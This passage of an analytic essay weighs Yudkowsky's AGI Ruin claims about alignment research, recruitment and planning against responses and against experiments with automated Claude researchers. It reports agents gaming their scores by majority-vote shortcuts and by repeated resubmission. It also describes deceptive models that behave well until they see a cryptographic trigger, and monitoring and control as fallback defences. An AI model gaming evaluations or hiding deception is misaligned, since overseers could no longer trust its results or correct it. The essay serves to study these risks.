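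He has also made at least one prediction with a deadline. In September 2022 he opened a prediction market where people could bet on whether, by the end of 2026, researchers would be able to look inside a language model and see a useful pattern whose meaning would have been unfamiliar to AI and cognitive science in 2006. He reportedly bet against this until the odds fell to 25%. A clear yes would count against his pessimism about interpretability, though it would not show that anyone could align the model.

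Yudkowsky does not think more theory would help today's researchers either. Replying to the review of Christiano's post, he denied wanting people to solve alignment on paper. He thinks guessing the answer is impossibly hard, even with some safe experiments on weak systems, so humanity should stop and first make people more intelligent. Once those people no longer expected success from things that sometimes fail, they could solve the problem however they liked. He thinks researchers need this judgement before they begin, whereas Christiano and Leike expect them to improve their judgement by doing the research.

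Leike's nearer goal is an AI that is as good as people are at alignment research and that they trust to do it. He thinks this AI could then work on aligning a superintelligence, so people don't need to do that directly. He argues that human experts will still be able to read and understand the work of a researcher at their own level.

### Research with and without a score

Two Anthropic projects have tried out parts of this plan. Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026) describes nine copies of Claude working on a stand-in for the supervision of superhuman AI. A weak model teaches a stronger one, and the researcher tries to get the stronger one to perform as well as it would with perfect teaching. The score is the share of the gap recovered:

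(strong model after weak teaching − weak model) ÷ (strong model after ideal teaching − weak model)

If the weak model got 60% of questions right and an ideally taught strong model got 80%, a strong model that got 70% after weak teaching would score 0.5. Two human researchers spent seven days refining earlier methods and reached a score of 0.23. The Claude agents reached 0.97 after five more days, at a cost of about $18,000.

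Their best method also worked on new tasks, scoring 0.94 in mathematics and 0.47 in coding. But Anthropic found no statistically significant improvement when it tried the method on Claude Sonnet 4 with its full production system. Anthropic tested only one idea this way, with a simple scoring method, so the failure may not mean much. Some agents also gamed the score. One noticed that the most common answer to a mathematics problem was usually correct, so it told the strong model to choose that answer and ignored the teacher.

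Chen, Wen and Kirchner's *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures* (August 2026) extended the approach to ten faults that existing benchmarks measure, including deception and flattery. For each fault, a team of Claude agents proposed training methods and scored them on several benchmarks. The top-scoring method for each fault also beat the untrained model on a benchmark the agents had never seen, and the gains held on models up to 4.7 times larger. The agents also beat ideas from 28 experienced safety researchers, but the comparison was uneven because the humans could not revise their ideas, while the agents' result was the best of about 150 attempts.

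These results count against the broadest reading of point 38. Where people have agreed on a measure, the field can tell better methods from worse ones, and checks on unseen tests catch some of the false successes. But even there, the cheating can add noise to the results. Chen and colleagues caught it in 39 of 1,601 attempts. In most, an agent resubmitted the same model to try for a higher score by chance, and one such rerun reached the top three on its list.

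Chen and colleagues warn that their results may not carry over to open-ended research that is hard to supervise. The agents also had no target to work towards when a fault was too new or rare to have a benchmark. Both situations are close to the ones that worry Yudkowsky.

Leike calls research without a clear measure of success "fuzzy". His team spent a good part of 2025 on hard fuzzy tasks, made little progress and doesn't really know why. As a workaround, he suggests letting AI researchers try many things, filtering the findings and repeating the most interesting experiments. Anthropic also thinks that volume might make up for poor research taste, in which case the bottleneck could move from having ideas to evaluating them. Its agents cost $22 an hour, and at that price a field that can't evaluate research will fill up with noise much faster than it would have in 2022 with Yudkowsky's hypothetical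 billion dollars.

Repeating an experiment exposes a lucky score, but not a mistake that every researcher makes. A reader of Leike's essay pointed out that human science corrects itself partly because separate groups make different mistakes and criticise one another. A thousand copies of one model may all make the same mistakes. They make small judgements throughout their work, such as which results to plot and which patterns to mention, and people can't check every one of these judgements.

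## Whether researchers can be bought or trained, and whether survival needs a plan

Yudkowsky thinks that few people can catch a mistake everyone else has missed, and that neither money nor training will reliably supply them. In points 39 to 41 of *AGI Ruin*, he claims that alignment needs researchers who notice lethal difficulties without anyone pointing them out, that success in a field with tight feedback loops doesn't show that someone can do this, and that anyone who can do it could have written his list unprompted. He could be right about the skill but wrong about how to test for it, so each claim needs its own evidence.

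### Noticing problems and solving them

If the first clear sign of a lethal problem is the disaster itself, someone has to think of the problem beforehand, and a recruit who only follows other people's arguments won't. That is a good reason to want some researchers with the ability Yudkowsky describes, but a weaker reason to want only them, because others can work on a problem once one person has described it clearly. In point 41 he is talking about "core" researchers, and his standard may suit the few people who decide what the field should worry about. But in point 39 he doubts that he will get real alignment work from anyone who waited for a persuasive argument, a group that includes nearly everyone.

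In *DeepMind alignment team opinions on AGI ruin arguments* (2022), eight members of the alignment team at DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, rated each point on Yudkowsky's list from agree to disagree and added unsigned comments. Some worked from his text and others from summaries of a sentence or two. The team acknowledged that using a single rating was a flaw, because people often agreed with a statement but not with how much danger Yudkowsky inferred from it. Many of these cases were recorded as "mostly agree", "unclear" or "mostly disagree". Separate scores for the statement and the danger would have shown the difference. The organiser later hoped that other groups would run the survey too, but apparently none did.

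Point 39 was among those the team disagreed with most. Most of the eight did not think researchers had to come up with all the arguments themselves to make progress, and one wrote that any existing research field seemed to contradict the idea. Another noticed that Yudkowsky says only that he can't train the ability, so somebody else might be better at it.

### Could anyone else have written the list?

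Evan Hubinger, who worked at MIRI at the time, objected to point 41 in the comments under *AGI Ruin* and quoted earlier writing that he thought already made many of the same points. A commenter compared three of the quoted passages with Yudkowsky's points, mostly accepted two as matches, and rejected the one for point 32. In that point, Yudkowsky argues that an AI able to imitate human writing well must be doing something comparable to human thought, and the passage Hubinger quoted was about something else. The same commenter thought *AGI Ruin* was clearer and franker about the danger than anything Hubinger had cited.

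Yudkowsky replied that his list was surely incomplete and invited Hubinger to name some foreseeable difficulties it left out, preferably ones Yudkowsky had not invented. Hubinger gave five off the top of his head. One concerned adversarial training, in which developers search for situations where a model misbehaves and train the behaviour away. A deceptive model could behave well until it sees a signal that it can check but its trainers cannot produce, such as the prime factors of a very large number. Another was that even perfect tools for looking inside a finished model could not prove it safe without access to its training, since the model might have hidden its deception with cryptography.

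He also cited Rice's theorem, which rules out any general procedure for deciding from a program's code whether it has a given non-trivial behavioural property. Developers therefore can't count on interpretability tools to identify well-behaved models in every case, although they could still look for an internal feature that guarantees the behaviour. A fourth difficulty is that when a model itself searches for algorithms, any preference developers built into its training may not carry over to the algorithms it finds.

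Yudkowsky urged Hubinger to expand this into a full post and keep going for as long as he could. He added that he had been trying to list more central difficulties than these. That may be so, but requiring the difficulties to be central changes the test. Hubinger had done what he was invited to do, and the two of them could reasonably disagree about whether his difficulties are central.

The word "unprompted" is harder to apply. Another commenter praised *Risks from Learned Optimization*, a 2019 paper that Hubinger co-wrote about AI systems that develop goals of their own during training, and imagined that Yudkowsky saw it as a publishable version of an idea he already had. Yudkowsky helped to found the field, so almost everyone in it has met his arguments, directly or second-hand, and hardly anyone can pass if that counts as prompting.

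Christiano disputes the test for a different reason. He thinks the list is mostly rhetoric or teaching and repeats points people had already made, so he sees no reason others should have prioritized writing it. He thinks researchers make more careful arguments about more important difficulties elsewhere. His example is a report on eliciting latent knowledge by the Alignment Research Center, which he founded. By his count, it describes at least ten difficulties as serious as the roughly twenty technical ones in *AGI Ruin*. About half of the ten also appear in *AGI Ruin*, and he considers the rest, if anything, more important because they bear on alignment methods people might really use.

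One of the ten starts from the problem that an AI trained on people's judgements of its answers will eventually learn their mistakes too. Yudkowsky says something similar in point 20. Christiano's report argues that the problem may remain even if the training data contains no mistakes. An AI that understands the world already contains a model of how humans judge things, so the easiest way for it to score well may still be to predict what a human would say. It would then repeat human errors in new situations. Some harmful actions also have no consequences people can recognise for many years, by which time the world may be too complicated for anyone to judge them.

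The report came out in December 2021, six months before *AGI Ruin*, so at least one other group could write at length about problems of this kind. This doesn't show that they would have done so if they had never heard of Yudkowsky.

Yudkowsky also treats the five years in which nobody wrote such a list as evidence that nobody could. The strength of this evidence depends on how likely a capable person was to write one. Suppose ten people could have written the list and each had a 5% chance of doing so. The chance that none of them would is 0.95¹⁰, or about 60%. Someone who started with even odds between "ten people could" and "nobody could" should then put only about 63% on "nobody could". If each of the ten had a 50% chance, the chance that none would write it is about one in a thousand, so the list's absence would be almost conclusive. One respondent in the DeepMind survey fits the 5% case.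 They claimed to have often literally written the arguments on the list that they agreed with, and thought the document added little except to shock people into action. A colleague mostly agreed with point 41, but thought that reading the list could be one of several things that together produce a real researcher.

Two weeks after *AGI Ruin*, Yudkowsky set readers a test in *Let's See You Write That Corrigibility Tag* (2022), asking them to write down principles for a corrigible AI before he published his. He said he didn't really believe in such tests, and that he would fail many that other people could devise around things they found easy. This is a more sensible view of tests than the one in point 41. Christiano was one of those who replied, and a DeepMind respondent endorsed Christiano's comment when rating Yudkowsky's point about corrigibility.

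### What have we tried?

In point 40, Yudkowsky claims that paying legible geniuses $5 million each would not turn them into great alignment researchers. The only comment on this in the DeepMind survey was "Not sure (what have we tried?)". Very little has been tried at that price. The nearest well-known case is Scott Aaronson, a computer scientist famous for his work on quantum computing theory, who joined OpenAI in 2022 to work on AI safety and stayed for two years. His best-known result there was a way to watermark a language model's text by slightly steering its choice of words, creating a pattern that a program could later detect. OpenAI built a prototype but had not released it by the time he left.

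Watermarking could help people catch fraud or cheating, but it isn't one of the lethal problems. Yudkowsky would probably say that a theorist had found a clean problem where his talent would show. But we can't infer from one man's two years on leave from a university what a hundred well-paid mathematicians would do, particularly if someone first spent six months teaching them where the difficulties lie.

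In early 2022 the Alignment Research Center offered prizes for proposals on eliciting latent knowledge. It received 197 proposals and paid out $274,000 in 32 prizes, the largest of which were $20,000, and 24 honourable mentions. Nobody solved the problem, but the contest showed that many people will attempt a hard alignment problem when someone explains it well and promises to read the answers. This is some evidence against the idea that newcomers only want easy problems. The prizes were too small to test Yudkowsky's claim about famous talent.

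Wentworth argues for recruiting physicists because he thinks newcomers lack technical skill, which universities already know how to teach. If they instead lack the rare, unteachable ability Yudkowsky describes, most physicists will lack it too.

Yudkowsky is not entirely consistent about recruitment. In his surviving world, people who would have become string theorists make real progress on alignment, yet they would be roughly the same people as in our world, chosen for roughly the same talents. He might answer that string theorists already work without quick experimental feedback, or that the surviving world started earlier and taught them better. Either answer would make recruitment more promising than point 40 suggests, and the second would mean that much of what recruits lack can be taught.

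### Paying after the work is done

Yudkowsky is slightly more hopeful about paying for good work after it is done. A grant committee has to predict who will do good work, but someone who pays afterwards only has to recognise it.

Suppose a funder has $1 million and 20 applicants, one of whom will produce something valuable. If the funder can't tell which, paying in advance means giving each of them $50,000. Paying afterwards means giving the whole million to the one who succeeded, but researchers need money while they work. An investor could supply it in return for the prize. One who thought an applicant had a 10% chance of winning could pay that person up to $100,000 without expecting to lose money. The predictions would then be made by investors, who lose their own money when they are wrong.

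Several readers of *AGI Ruin* were already trying to build this. One from Manifold Markets, a site where people bet on future events, called the idea "equity for public goods" and asked for funders and web developers. Another was on a team about to receive a grant through the FTX Future Fund, the charitable arm of a cryptocurrency exchange. The exchange and the fund both collapsed five months later. Yudkowsky had written that the promise of payment must be credible, and a researcher who had spent those months working towards a reward from that fund would not have received it. The scheme also needs a buyer who can recognise good alignment work.

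### Harsh verdicts and newcomers

If talented people are scarce, insulting them has a downside. A commenter under *AGI Ruin* praised Yudkowsky for building the field but thought it counterproductive to insult people who might help, or to demand that they admit he is smarter than they are. Yudkowsky answered that he had spent years being politer and less personal, but people had nodded along and gone on with their lives. He didn't expect bluntness to work either, but he preferred to fail in a new way.

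The harsher tone did work for at least one reader, who wrote that it had led them to make different life decisions. Another described three moments when Yudkowsky's severity had changed their plans, and a third argued that AI safety had achieved too little because its advocates avoided confrontation. These replies are evidence that harshness moves some people, but they can't show how many others it drives away, because people who close the page after reading that they will never be core researchers don't leave comments.

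### What "plan" has to mean

Yudkowsky claims in points 42 and 43 that surviving worlds have a plan and that ours does not. Christiano accepts much of the second claim. He wrote in 2022 that no current plan for aligning AI was particularly likely to work without a lot of iteration and modification, and he described the current situation as a general intention to learn more and improve if alignment turned out to be a real problem. In case the problem is severe and arrives quickly, he would much rather start with something that looks workable on paper. But he doesn't think surviving worlds have a plan in Yudkowsky's sense, and he doubts that Yudkowsky has an accurate picture of what successful plans look like.

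The two claims can be combined only if "plan" means the same thing in both. It could mean a complete design with a solution to every lethal problem. Nobody had that in 2022, so the claim about our world would be true. But the claim about surviving worlds would then be very strong, because few large projects start with a complete design. In May 1961, President Kennedy committed the United States to a Moon landing, but NASA did not settle on how its astronauts would get there and back until 1962. It then flew a long series of tests before attempting a landing. Yudkowsky would object that alignment allows no such series at the point that matters, and if he is right, a nearly complete design may be necessary.

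If a plan is a written account of what a developer intends to try, then surviving worlds probably have plans, but several companies in our world have them too. One of the eight respondents in the DeepMind survey said that, depending on what "plan" means, either a plan exists or many surviving worlds don't have one. The team as a whole disagreed with point 42 more than with almost any other point on the list.

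Both claims would be plausible if "plan" meant something between these. A useful plan would state its assumptions, how the developer would find out that one had failed, and what the developer would do then. It could leave technical problems open. Yudkowsky could fairly say that a world that can't produce even this is in trouble, and Christiano could accept it without supposing that anyone solves alignment on paper.

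Google DeepMind's *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025), by Rohin Shah and colleagues, can be compared with these meanings. It concentrates on deliberate misuse of AI and on misalignment, and mostly sets aside accidents and harms that arise from interactions among many people and institutions. It proposes two lines of defence against misalignment. Developers first try to build an aligned model, partly by using AI to help people judge work they could not easily check alone. In case this fails, they also limit what the model can do by monitoring it and controlling its access to other systems.

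This is clearly a plan in the weak sense. It also meets part of the middle standard, since Shah and colleagues state their assumptions, including that AI's general capabilities will not make large sudden jumps. Much of the rest is research that someone still has to do, so it isn't a complete design. Yudkowsky would object to the assumption about sudden jumps, because he expects fast gains in capability that break many safety measures at once. But people can debate a stated assumption and watch for signs that it is failing, which makes it a better kind of gap than the ones he complained about in 2022.

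*Reevaluating AGI Ruin in 2026* says that the main safety story at AI companies has the same basis. Each new model is only a little different from the last, so developers can apply their best methods, learn from the results and improve the methods for the next model. A commenter there explained how this could fail without any sudden jump. If an AI starts 50 points below the level at which it could do serious harm and gains one point a month, the danger is zero for 50 months, and every release seems to confirm that the methods work. After that the danger rises, although the AI's capabilities are still growing at the same rate. A plan built on small steps therefore needs tests that can detect trouble below the threshold, while a failure is still harmless.

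Another commenter doubted that Anthropic has such tests. The commenter described Anthropic's plan as applying every method it has and hoping that they are good enough by the time a model can improve its own successors. The commenter argued that these methods partly rely on models being unable to hide their misalignment, and that this is becoming less safe to assume as models improve. The review's writer had not read the documents in question but thought it very possible that the argument was right. He also complained that *AGI Ruin* does not say how capable a system must be before the current approach fails, which a company would need to know to decide when to stop.

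### Who looks for the flaws

Yudkowsky says key people in a surviving world look for the flaws in their own plans, but in our world outsiders do some of that work. METR, a nonprofit that tests AI systems, has evaluated models from Anthropic and OpenAI. Apollo Research, which looks for signs that models deceive their developers, tested OpenAI's o1 in 2024.

Several organisations now employ people to run such tests for dangerous behaviour, which partly addresses Yudkowsky's complaint that the world had left this work to him. Outsiders may also report flaws that an employee hoping for promotion would keep quiet about.

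But point 43 also contains a warning about this division of labour. If a company's leaders think finding flaws is the outside testers' job, they may propose plans they have not tried hard to break, and the testers can examine only what their access and time allow. A published evaluation can show what flaws outsiders found in a model. The testers would have to examine internal objections as closely as the models to learn whether the company's own staff had already found those flaws and what they did about them.
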